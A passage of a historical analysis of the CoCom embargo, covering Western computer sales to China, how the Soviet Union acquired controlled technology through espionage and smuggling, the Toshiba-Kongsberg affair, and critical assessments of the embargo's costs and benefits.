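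The compromise gave Washington much less than the inspections it had wanted. A resident technician might notice if the centre stopped processing seismic data, but could hardly be sure what else the machine was doing.

More requests followed, and members began to argue about who should submit them. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve an IBM 370/138 for a factory in Shenyang. Japan objected that IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine from parts made mostly outside the United States, so Japan should submit the request. West Germany agreed, having had similar disputes over IBM's German subsidiary. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted it instead, and CoCom approved it. When West Germany asked to sell Siemens computers to Chinese universities that November, Japan reluctantly consented because it could find no compelling reason to object.

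Gong concludes that competition for Chinese orders and cooperation in CoCom together wore down the restrictions on China. The computer cases support this, because competing exporters still needed one another's consent, but the cases also suggest that politics mattered more than precedent. The United States refused the B-7700 while it was trying to treat China and the Soviet Union alike for the sake of détente, and it became much more generous when relations with Moscow worsened.

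### Preference for China

In 1979 the Carter administration began to favour China over the Soviet Union. In February the State Department advised allies to discuss sensitive sales to China with Washington directly and to avoid raising special arrangements in CoCom. In August Vice President Mondale told Chinese leaders that the United States would ease controls on several advanced technologies, and in October the Defense Department changed its guidelines to allow some computer sales to China that it would still refuse to the Soviet Union.

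West German officials told the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1979 that CoCom might well collapse if it introduced a new differential in China's favour. They thought it could survive only if it treated all communist countries equally. French officials feared that special treatment for China would make a mockery of the security interests that CoCom was supposed to protect.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, the United States proposed favouring China in CoCom. Norway and the Netherlands quickly agreed. The French delegate wanted more discussion and asked the United States to approve three French sales to China that it had been holding up. France agreed within weeks. Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other country should receive the same preference, while Japan asked for careful checks on safeguards. In 1968 American delegates had cited nuclear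 weapons as a reason to sell China no computers, but in 1982 the United States and Japan agreed to approve sales to China of two computers, the Hitachi M-180 and IBM 3033, that were powerful enough to help with nuclear development.

The new differential nearly overwhelmed CoCom. The Los Angeles Times article *Red Tape Snarls High-Tech Trade* reported that by early 1985 the United States had 877 requests pending there, 807 of them for sales to China, and that even the simplest technology could take a year to clear. One American official complained in the article that the committee could no longer focus on the Soviet bloc. Washington had feared that West European governments would demand easier sales to Eastern Europe in return for faster decisions on China. Instead, Britain, France and West Germany urged Washington to go further, probably because they were all selling more to China and so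 none of them lost business by agreeing.

Officials called the level of technology that China could buy on easier terms the "green line". In the mid-1980s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Export Policy and National Security*, the United States sold China technology below the line without controls. FCO (1992), a briefing in the files of the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, records that China still had preferential treatment in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and the United States wanted to end the preference by giving the former Soviet republics better terms than China. This was a problem for Britain, because it expected other CoCom members to treat Hong Kong increasingly as part of China as the 1997 handover approached.

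### When two sets of rules hold

China got around the stricter rules in the 1950s by trading with its Soviet-bloc allies. By 1980 China and the Soviet bloc were rivals. China had little reason to pass advanced Western computers on to Moscow, so CoCom members could sell more to China without losing control of what the Soviet Union received. West Germany had a stronger case against the 1978 American proposal to favour Romania, because technology sold to Eastern Europe could easily reach the Soviet Union. Any system that sorts buyers into tiers, including the American AI rule of 2025, depends on buyers in the looser tier having reasons not to supply those in the stricter one.

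Support for a differential also depends on which suppliers lose business. The first differential hurt only allied exporters, since the American government already forbade its own firms to trade with China. The second hurt American firms most. In March 1972 the State Department observed that the embargo covered advanced American computers and communications equipment but not less advanced foreign products. Nixon accepted the State Department's advice to end the differential, despite resistance from the Defense Department, and in 1974 he removed the extra American restrictions on selling computers to China.

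British officials noticed that Washington was more flexible about its own exports. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of Britain's part in the embargo, recounts that the United States relaxed controls on satellite earth stations for China in 1971 but objected to the sale of Rolls-Royce military engines in 1973. Even so, British officials wanted to keep CoCom because they thought British firms would otherwise face unrestricted competition from less scrupulous rivals.

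## How the Soviet Union obtained controlled technology

In September 1985 the Office of the US Secretary of Defense published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a white paper on how the Soviet Union acquired technology that CoCom's members were trying to keep from it. The CIA directed the study and 22 agencies contributed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup*. The white paper includes statistics that Soviet officials had compiled for their own superiors.

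The Soviet Union had two programmes for obtaining controlled technology, which it apparently ran separately. In one, the Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) collected documents and single samples of equipment for weapons designers to study and copy. In the other, the trade diversion programme, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought production equipment in quantity for Soviet factories.

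A spy can photograph the one set of drawings a designer needs to understand how a radar works, but the dozens of furnaces needed in a computer chip factory have to be shipped. American officials therefore saw the VPK's programme mainly as a problem for counterintelligence and company security, and trade diversion mainly as a problem for export controls.

### The VPK's shopping lists

The VPK consisted of the ministers who ran the Soviet defence industries, and it coordinated the development of every Soviet weapon. Its collection cycle, as the white paper describes it, ran as follows:

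1. A design bureau in one of 12 industrial ministries asked for a Western document or piece of equipment.
2. The VPK turned the request into a "requirement", which named the item, the ministry that wanted it and often the company that had it. It also set a maximum price. The VPK allowed more than $3.5 million for an American Mark 46 torpedo and about $140,000 for documents on the space shuttle's control system.
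3. It assigned the requirement to one or more collectors. These were the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences, two state committees and the East European intelligence services.
4. The State Committee for Science and Technology processed what the collectors brought back and monitored how well the industries absorbed it.
5. Each ministry evaluated what it had received. The VPK combined the evaluations in an annual report to the head of the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, with totals for documents, samples, requirements met and rubles saved.

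One requirement from the mid-1970s concerned the IBM 370, a family of American mainframe computers. The Ministry of the Radio Industry, which made large computers, wanted technical documentation on several models, operating-system data no older than 1974, and information about IBM's new projects. The VPK gave the job to the KGB and named IBM as the source.

The ministry wanted the material for Ryad, a Soviet series of computers that copied the architecture and functions of the IBM 360 and 370. Copying an architecture means building a machine that carries out the same instructions, so the designers needed manuals at least as much as a computer to take apart. The KGB also obtained computer disk systems, which went into disk drives for military versions of Ryad.

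Legal trade also helped. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for technology controls, complained to Congress that Washington was approving exports that supported Ryad. He argued that advanced Western computers had given the Soviet Union the means to develop its own, according to *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984), an Air & Space Forces Magazine article that is openly hostile to Moscow. Licensing officers could block the export of a mainframe, but they had no control over manuals copied for the KGB.

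Soviet engineers copied chips as well. Their version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor included the American part number in its own. American analysts expected copying to become harder, because newer chips required engineers to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the steps that produced them. The original might be out of date by the time they finished.

### What the figures count

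In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and its collectors met about a third of them, wholly or in part. The white paper treats the unmet requirements as a strong sign that Western security and export controls were having some effect, and the growth in requirements, about 15 per cent a year, as a sign that the collectors were succeeding and the ministries had come to expect more. Both inferences may be right, but requests could also have grown because ministries lost nothing by asking, and some requirements may have gone unmet only because the KGB had more urgent work.

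More than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western equipment or documents. The benefit in about two-thirds was a higher "technical level", a phrase that could cover almost any improvement. Designers shortened or skipped a stage of research in 27 per cent, while 5 per cent were new projects and 2 per cent changed direction. Virtually every Soviet military project apparently benefited, so the total is a poor measure of how much any of them gained.

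Other figures suggest that much of the material was of limited use. The industries used about half the equipment they received and a fifth of the documents. Soviet evaluators rated only 5 to 10 per cent of the satisfied requirements as most significant.

Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved their aviation and radar industries five years, along with work that would have cost $55 million in the United States. The radar described in the documents became the basis for new Soviet fighter radars that could detect aircraft flying below. Yet the time needed to field an advanced Soviet weapon stayed about the same, so Western technology seems to have improved Soviet weapons more than it sped up their arrival in service.

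Soviet ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. Over the same period, the VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, or some 2.5 billion in total. If it spent most of that, the programme cost more than the reported savings, though the VPK was also paying for speed and quality. American officials conceded that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but still thought the totals conservative because they left out capital costs.

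About 76 per cent of the documents and equipment that the Soviets judged most significant were probably under some form of Western control. Stricter export licensing would not have kept all of these from the Soviets, because they included classified documents, which no company would have applied to export, and because Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 90 per cent of the most significant acquisitions.

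The Defense Department had an interest in making the losses look large. When Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger presented the white paper, he claimed that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union", and the paper ends by calling for strict controls on important dual-use products. The Soviet officials who produced the original numbers also had reason to exaggerate, because they were reporting on the success of their own programme. Outsiders could not check the figures because the Pentagon would not say how it had obtained them.

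### Farewell

Many of the figures probably came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named "Farewell". He was an engineer in Directorate T, the KGB's department for scientific and technical espionage, where he evaluated what its officers abroad, known as Line X, had collected. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) reports that a man who worked with French counter-espionage had once helped Vetrov hide an incident in Paris from Soviet officials.

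Vetrov photographed about 4,000 KGB documents and gave them to the French. In July 1981 President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him, and the documents soon reached the CIA. Gus Weiss, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that until then he and a few other American officials had suspected an organised Soviet effort but could not prove it. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and listed what Directorate T had wanted, what it had obtained and what it still lacked.

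Weiss recalled that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements, at least twice the rate in the white paper. He may have meant the KGB's own assignments over several years, whereas the white paper's rate covers the whole VPK list one year at a time. Given the discrepancy, neither rate should carry much weight.

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States use the list of unmet requirements to supply products that would look genuine but fail later. By his account, the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI did so. Faulty chips went into Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. NATO governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, which wrecked Line X in Europe. The Soviet authorities arrested Vetrov after he killed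 a fellow KGB officer, discovered his spying during the investigation, and executed him in 1983.

The best-known part of the story, that planted software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline, is also the most doubtful. Thomas Reed, another member of the National Security Council staff, made the claim in a 2004 memoir, as The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported. Reed dated the explosion to the summer of 1982. Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the region at the time, called this "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He said he knew of only one such explosion, in April, and that an official commission had blamed it on workers who had laid the pipe badly.

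There is better testimony for the sabotage programme than for the explosion. Pchelintsev had an obvious motive for denying that the CIA had fooled his service. But Weiss, who had reason to claim credit, wrote only that "flawed turbines" had gone into a gas pipeline and did not mention an explosion. The timing also raises doubts. If Weiss made his proposal in January, a summer explosion left about six months for the software to be written, stolen by the KGB and installed, and then to fail. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) reported that freedom-of-information requests on the episode were pending.

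### What a licensing office could not stop

Export controls could do little to stop espionage. William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, photographed more than 20 classified reports for Polish intelligence and received about $110,000 over three years. Licensing officers had no chance to block the transfer because nobody applied for an export licence. Better vetting might have helped, since Bell's security clearance had gone 28 years without a review.

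Most of the roughly 100,000 documents that Soviet collectors acquired each year were open literature. About 90 per cent were unclassified, although some of those were company secrets or subject to export controls. Studies by NASA and its contractors were the most important unclassified source on aerospace. Collectors also targeted at least 35 scientific conferences, and the number of American universities they targeted rose from about 20 to more than 60. The white paper suggests keeping sensitive government information out of public databases, but acknowledges that this might hinder American research.

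Governments could stop legal purchases only if they recognised the danger before the sale. In the 1970s the Soviet Union legally bought American machines for grinding the small, very precise ball bearings used in missile guidance. Richard Perle later blamed such technology for giving a Soviet missile the most accurate warhead in the world. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) says only that the Soviet Union could produce precision bearings sooner than it would have on its own.

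The Kama River truck plant shows how legally sold equipment could later serve the army. The Soviet Union spent about seven years building the plant, using more than $1.5 billion worth of American and West European equipment and technology. In 1981 the plant began making trucks to military specifications, and Soviet forces used Kama trucks in Afghanistan. The CIA called this kind of change "in-place diversion" because the equipment stayed at the site for which it was sold. A licence could forbid military production, but enforcing that condition would require checks for as long as the plant ran.

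About 30 companies owned by communist states but registered in the West operated in the United States, where they could legally buy and study controlled equipment. They broke export law only if they sent the equipment or technical data abroad without a licence.

### The trade diversion programme

Export controls could help most against the smuggling of production equipment. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. In one year, its illegal purchases included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces and 10 mask aligners, which position circuit patterns on a wafer. The white paper sometimes describes all the equipment acquired over the whole period as illegal, but one passage says that the 2,500 pieces included uncontrolled equipment, so an unknown share was legal to sell.

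American officials believed that this equipment had helped cut the West's lead in microelectronics from 10 or 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years. This must have been a guess, since Perle had told Congress not long before that the lead was three to five years. The amount of equipment that got through does not by itself show whether the embargo still slowed the Soviet Union.

Before 1980 the Soviet Union openly bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, mostly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After governments placed controls on those sales, it continued to acquire silicon through diversions. The smuggled supply may well have been smaller or more expensive, but the white paper has no figures for quantity or price.

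The Soviet Union usually left the smuggling to Western businessmen. They worked for a fee or commission, signed contracts in Moscow, and then chose the suppliers, front companies and shipping routes themselves. American officials had identified more than 300 firms involved, in over 30 countries. Because Soviet officers had little contact with the smugglers, counterintelligence services had little to watch. The white paper suggests that stronger enforcement of trade law might work better.

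Richard Mueller, a West German, was the most notorious of these traders and at one time had more than 75 companies. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union several VAX computers, powerful American machines useful for designing chips. They went from the United States to a company he controlled in South Africa, and from there through West Germany and Sweden, a neutral country outside CoCom. West German and Swedish customs officers seized seven of the 15 containers. Stephen Bryen, a Defense Department official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the rest reached the Soviet Union.

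A licensing officer could have stopped Mueller's shipment at the start by finding out who owned the South African company. After that, the computers were in foreign ports with papers naming a plausible buyer. American prosecutors had already indicted Mueller in 1977 but could not extradite him because illegal trading was not an extraditable offence.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In the most notorious violation of CoCom's rules, the manufacturers lied to their own governments. In 1979 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, asked a small Japanese trading company called Wako Koeki to find suppliers of computer-controlled milling machines for cutting ships' propellers. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. But Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam was already attracting the attention of export officials, so the large trading house C. Itoh took over the deal (Wicken 1988,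 *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies).

CoCom's rules allowed members to sell the Soviet Union controllers that moved a machine tool along two axes at once. Additional axes let the cutting tool follow the complicated curves of a propeller blade. For about $17 million, Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four two-storey machines that could move along nine axes at once and cut propellers up to 11 metres across. The buyer insisted that the electronic controllers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, which signed a contract for about $2 million in April 1981.

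Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler, two-axis model to improve an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg made a similar claim to the Norwegian authorities about its controller. Customs officers in both countries relied on the companies' paperwork and could not realistically inspect the goods. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, and employees of both companies travelled there to install them. Toshiba Machine later sold four more propeller machines, each with five axes, for $10.7 million and disguised them as drilling machines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

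According to Wicken, the sale was exposed after Wako Koeki dismissed its Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai. He reportedly threatened to reveal the sale unless Toshiba paid him, and when it refused, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. King's College London mentions another version, in which the Pentagon became suspicious after noticing that Soviet submarines were quieter. The Japanese government took a year to admit that anything had happened, even though it had American intelligence on the sale. It denied the allegations three times between early 1986 and March 1987, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA analyst who worked on the affair.

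Lawyers hired by Toshiba later found that Toshiba Machine's top managers had knowingly authorised the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Their report also described burned records and whistle-blowers whom the company had silenced, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and banned C. Itoh from selling them machine tools for three months. Toshiba Machine's president and two executives of its parent company resigned. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software later. The three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and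 prosecuted staff. In August 1988 Congress imposed trade sanctions on the firms despite objections from the Reagan administration, which preferred to work with its allies to improve CoCom.

The Pentagon claimed that the machines had made Soviet submarines much quieter and that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion. The claim about noise was plausible, since smoother propellers are quieter. Some estimates of the damage reached $100 billion, and the figures vary too widely for anyone to have measured it. King's College London treats a reported twentyfold reduction in noise as an allegation. The story was also useful to Defense Department officials, many of whom, according to *The Toshiba Case*, leaked CIA information to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and submarine detection.

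Toshiba Machine had installed only two of the nine-axis models by December 1983, and the five-axis models were not all working until late 1984. If a submarine was already quiet before the machines were in use, they cannot be the reason. Propellers are also only one source of a submarine's noise.

Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controllers over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Many ended up in military plants, and some helped to make submarine propellers. Even if better propellers did make the submarines quieter, it would be hard to say how much Toshiba's eight machines contributed.

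## What CoCom's embargo achieved and what it cost

The Soviet Union obtained much of what CoCom's members tried to withhold, but that alone does not make the embargo a failure. Its defenders credited it with four achievements, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Aim | What would show success | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The Soviet Union never had the item, or never had enough of it to matter | What it would have bought if it could |
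| Delay | It had the item later | The date it would have had it without controls |
| Higher cost | It paid more, in money or effort | The price of an ordinary purchase |
| Alliance unity | Members kept to common rules and did not fall out over them | How they would have cooperated without CoCom |

The embargo's official purpose was to prevent or delay improvements in the Warsaw Pact's military capabilities, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 study. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO had decided in the early 1950s to rely on better technology instead of matching the Soviet bloc's numbers of troops and weapons. A technological lead of a few years was therefore useful even if the Soviet Union eventually caught up.

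The VAX computers that Richard Mueller smuggled in 1983 show that the embargo could fail to deny goods and still raise the cost of getting them. Some containers got through, but the smuggler's fee and the containers that customs officers seized added to the cost.

The last column of the table is the difficult one because it requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the embargo. Economists often measure the effect of a trade restriction by comparing sales before and after it, but the United States had controlled exports to the Soviet bloc continuously since 1948. There was also no similar country free of the embargo to compare with the Soviet Union.

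Raising Soviet costs is the easiest aim to test because the prices paid can be compared with market prices. Intelligence sources told the 1987 panel that the Soviet Union was paying at least twice the market price for dual-use technology it bought illegally. The panel concluded that controls hindered Soviet buyers and raised their costs but "rarely" stopped them completely. This is probably the best-supported finding about the embargo, though it may not amount to much, since a government that badly wants a computer for a missile programme can usually afford to pay double.

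It is harder to tell whether stricter controls worked better. Soviet officials estimated that about 70 per cent of the Western items they acquired in 1976–80 were under export controls, and the panel reported the same share for 1981–85, when controls were tighter. Tightening may have achieved nothing, or the share may have held steady because governments had put more items under control. Nor does the share show whether the total number of items acquired fell. The later figure is also less certain, since Vladimir Vetrov, the source of the earlier one, was under arrest well before 1985.

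### How far behind Soviet computing was

Western estimates mostly put the Soviet lag in computing at three to ten years. Time reported that range just after the US government blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to the Soviet Union, adding that the lag varied by branch of the technology and that Western experts did not think it was closing. But in its 1985 white paper, the Pentagon judged that the gap in microelectronics had fallen by about half in a decade.

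The 1987 National Academies panel disagreed, at least about technology in general. Its *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* put the Soviet Union about five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that it was catching up. The panel had access to intelligence reports but gave no machine-by-machine comparison, so its figure is an informed judgement. Its successor panel estimated the lag at five to ten years or more at the end of 1990.

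Both panels also used a Defense Department scorecard of 20 military technologies. The United States led in 13 in 1986 and 15 in 1990, and the National Academies took this as a sign that the overall American advantage had grown. However, the department had changed the categories. It dropped nuclear warheads, in which the two countries had been equal, and split materials into two entries, with the Soviet Union ahead in armour. The United States moved from equal to ahead in two fields, but one of these was power sources, which the 1986 list defined as mobile power and the 1990 list as pulsed power. The scorecard is decent evidence that the Soviet Union was not catching up in the late 1980s, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the American lead was growing.

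Soviet weapons in service were often as modern as Western ones, even though Soviet industry was years behind. The Soviet armed forces got first choice of the best scientists, equipment and stolen designs. Western weapons often contained older technology than the products in Western shops.

### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose that the performance of computers at a given price doubles every two years, and that one side always gets each generation late:

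| Delay | Doublings missed | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 2 times |
| 4 years | 2 | 4 times |
| 6 years | 3 | 8 times |
| 10 years | 5 | 32 times |

On this assumption, a lag of five to ten years means the best Western computers are roughly six to 32 times as powerful as the best Soviet ones. The ratio stays the same while the lag does, but only because the West keeps improving. If Western progress stopped, the Soviet Union would catch up within five to ten years.

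The embargo deserves credit only for the part of the lag that it caused. If the Soviet Union would have been four years behind without controls and was six years behind with them, the embargo doubled the gap from fourfold to eightfold.

A large performance gap also matters less for some jobs than for others. Codebreakers or weapons designers may always have a use for more computing power, but a computer that is good enough to guide a missile will still be good enough when the other side has one eight times as fast. In that case the embargo delays the missile by a few years and has no further effect.

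### How much of the lag the embargo caused

Soviet technology lagged for many reasons besides CoCom's embargo. The 1987 National Academies panel described a system in which secrecy cut laboratories off from one another, from the design bureaus that used their results and from the West. Scientists duplicated each other's work and missed errors that outside reviewers would have caught. Factory managers often ignored orders to adopt new methods because they feared missing their current production quotas.

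Copying Western designs tied Soviet industry to equipment that was out of date by the time the copies worked, and the panel thought this might have preserved or even widened the Soviet lag, particularly in computing. Copying was also difficult. American firms needed considerable time to reproduce their own products at foreign subsidiaries, even when they could hand over every detail of the process. The panel inferred that losing a few units of most products did little military harm. It made an exception for "keystone equipment", such as precision grinders for ball bearings, because a few of these machines could produce large quantities of other goods.

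If that is right, the embargo probably contributed mostly by restricting manufacturing equipment and know-how, and less by keeping finished computers out of Soviet hands. This also fits Soviet priorities, since the Soviet trade diversion programme bought furnaces and crystal growers for chip factories in bulk.

However, the embargo and the Soviet decision to copy were partly linked. Cappiello (2010), in a history thesis on computer exports in the 1960s, argues that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet technology policy, and that together they widened the gap far more than anyone expected. A country that cannot openly license a design or hire the firm that made it has more reason to copy. The embargo may therefore have contributed to some of the harm that copying did, but the Soviet preference for self-reliance and secrecy would have limited cooperation with Western firms in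 any case.

Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, makes the much stronger claim that the controls were almost as important as NATO in defeating the Soviet Union. As evidence, he says that Russia after 1989 looked like America in the early 1950s. But after the cuts of the 1950s, CoCom controlled few of the things that would have made daily life in Russia look modern, so it did not cause the lack of modern shops, kitchens and cars there. If the comparison is fair, it suggests that the Soviet economy fell behind in goods it was free to import, which points to causes at home. Marks concedes that the controls worked better because the Soviet Union had largely chosen to isolate itself from Western trade.

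Weapons are also a problem for his argument. They were under the strictest controls, yet they were what the Soviet Union was best at making. Soviet weapons might have been better still without the embargo, but their quality suggests that where the Soviet state chose to direct its money and talent mattered more than what CoCom's members refused to sell.

### The Pentagon's estimate of the benefits

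The only major attempt to put a price on the embargo's benefits was a study that the Defense Department sponsored in 1985. Military and technical experts looked at a sample made up mainly of applications that the US government had refused in 1983 and 1984, all for exports directly to the Soviet bloc. From some 2,000 applications, they picked out 79 that involved important and up-to-date military technology. They estimated that obtaining and using these items would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years, and that NATO countries would have had to spend about the same amount to counter the improvement in Soviet forces.

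These estimates assume that a refusal in Washington kept the technology from the Soviet Union for the whole period. Nobody checked whether the Soviet Union had obtained the same thing from a smuggler or another supplier, or whether its factories could have used it. The National Academies panel asked the department for the data behind the figures but did not receive them. It also found no support in the study for the more widely quoted claim that the Soviet acquisition programme was costing the West $20 billion to $50 billion a year.

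The number of cases is more informative than the dollar figures. Even a department that wanted strict controls found important technology in only about 4 per cent of the applications. The panel concluded that most of the controls' benefits probably came from a fairly narrow range of products.

### What the controls cost American firms

The best-known estimate of the costs comes from the 1987 study, for which the panel hired the consultant William Finan. Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, put the cost to the American economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion:

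| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost export sales to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost export sales to communist countries | 1.4 |
| Firms' administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Value of licences refused | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |

Refused licences account for only about 5% of the total cost. Nearly two-thirds comes from lost sales to Western countries, which the US government would mostly have allowed. Finan attributed these losses to foreign customers switching suppliers to avoid American delays, paperwork and re-export rules.

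Finan based his estimate of those lost sales on how exports of analytic instruments, a type of laboratory equipment, responded to two changes in licensing rules. In April 1984 the Commerce Department freed about half the categories of these instruments from individual licensing, and eight months later it put many of them back under control. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, the panel's consultants found that exports had risen about 7 per cent above the level they would otherwise have reached, and then fallen 12 per cent below it. Finan took 10 per cent as the normal loss and applied it to all goods that American firms exported under individual licences to CoCom countries, except Canada. He raised the rate for other Western countries, halved it for goods under bulk licences and cut it to a tenth for exports that needed no application.

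The experiment is good evidence that licensing cost instrument makers some sales, but it is not enough to support the total. Instrument makers had strong foreign competitors, whereas Finan reasoned that customers were less likely to leave American suppliers of the most advanced goods because they had no other source. Some buyers may also have rushed their orders in 1984 in case the controls came back, which would exaggerate both the rise and the fall. Finan replied that his interviews and surveys gave similar results and that he had no reason to think instruments were unusual.

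He also considered his total conservative, because it left out small firms that never tried to export and foreign manufacturers that had stopped using American parts. But it also counts some money twice. Research spending and profit both come out of sales revenue, so adding them to lost sales makes the total somewhat too high.

The widely reported figures for jobs and national income depend on further assumptions. Finan multiplied $7.3 billion in lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion to get 188,000 jobs. He doubled most of the losses, and tripled the loss of research spending, to get a $17.1 billion reduction in gross national product. Both calculations assume that the workers and factories that would have made the exports stood idle instead.

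Craig Elwell, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, explained the objection in *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs* (2000). When a country exports less, most of the people and machines involved go on to make something else, though less profitably. From studies of other trade policies, he estimated the national loss at 5 to 35 per cent of the lost exports. Applied to Finan's $7.3 billion, that range gives a loss of about $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion a year. He acknowledged that the loss could be larger if controls reduced innovation in the long run, but he thought the evidence for this was uncertain.

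More recent research has had a clear starting date to work from, which studies of CoCom lacked. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, Basker and Kamal (2026) studied firms affected by the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia. The firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, and Basker and Kamal concluded that the domestic costs went beyond the sales the rules directly blocked. This supports the direction of Finan's argument but does not confirm his figures.

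Finan compared the American system with an imaginary one in which every CoCom member applied the same rules. His $9.3 billion is therefore mostly the cost of being stricter than the allies, not the cost of CoCom. Comparing it with the Pentagon's estimate does not show that the embargo cost more than it was worth, because the Pentagon estimated the benefit of refusing important technology to the Soviet bloc, while Finan estimated the cost of American procedures in trade that went largely to friendly countries. The Heritage Foundation argued that lost sales were small beside the defence spending that controls saved, but this does not justify the procedures that lost the sales if those procedures saved little defence spending.

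The panel presented Finan's figures but did not base its recommendations on them. It also did not blame controls for America's trade problems. Controls were "not a leading cause" of the recent decline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

### Too many items on the list

A sample of American licence applications supports the case for a shorter list, independently of these totals. The National Academies panel examined 1,618 applications and found that 90 per cent were for exports to non-communist countries. About a third were for goods so ordinary that members could sell them even to the Soviet bloc without asking CoCom. Licensing officers took about as long over these as over the most sensitive items. An American customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

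One American company waited 910 days for a licence to sell a $450,000 spectrometer, an instrument for analysing chemical samples, to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. Spectrometers were not on the American control list, but the microprocessors and disk drives in this one were, even though manufacturers in several countries made such parts by the million. By the time the company got its licence in November 1985, a German competitor had sold several similar instruments to the Soviet bloc, so the delay had not kept the technology out.

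Small firms bore the heaviest burden. In the panel's survey, they were two and a half times as likely as large exporters to have an application refused. About half of all respondents said they had lost sales over the previous year, primarily because of export controls. Exporters had an obvious interest in reporting such losses, but that is a less likely explanation for the differences between small and large firms.

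By 1991 the panel's successor at the National Academies was more definite, reporting that the economic harm had come "almost entirely" from rules that the United States applied and its allies did not. It found no good figures for what controls had cost the computer industry, and thought that controls were at most a secondary reason for the industry's decline against foreign competitors. It was more worried that the control list changed too slowly. Governments had set a performance threshold for supercomputers and then left it largely unchanged until ordinary office machines began to exceed it.

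As a remedy, American law allowed controls to be dropped on goods that the Soviet bloc could easily get elsewhere. The Commerce Department was supposed to assess this foreign availability in about 90 days, but the General Accounting Office found in 1988 that assessments took an average of 16 months and that some cases had been open for nearly four years. If performance doubles every two years, the best computers become about 60 per cent faster in 16 months, so better machines could easily be on sale by the time the department finished assessing one.

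### What it did for the alliance

CoCom's members had agreed from the start that the Soviet Union should not have the West's best military technology, and they mostly kept to that in the 1980s. In 1982 they sent ministers or other senior officials to a CoCom meeting for the first time in 25 years. They then added machine tools, chip-making equipment and software to the embargo list. They did this despite a deep recession and a bitter dispute over American attempts to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The 1987 National Academies panel judged the result "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect".

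This is good evidence that the members could cooperate on a common embargo under strain, but weaker evidence that CoCom brought them closer together, because they already had NATO and a common adversary. Some of the worst quarrels came from measures the United States took outside CoCom, including the pipeline sanctions and its re-export rules.

Agreement among the members was also becoming less useful. Most did little to check what happened to controlled goods they sold outside the group, which the panel called the weakest link in the system. The 1991 National Academies study reported that by 1990 diversion and legal purchases in non-member countries had overtaken espionage as the Soviet Union's main sources of Western technology. Even before CoCom lifted controls on most personal computers that year, Soviet buyers could legally get them from Taiwan or South Korea if the machines contained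 no controlled American parts.

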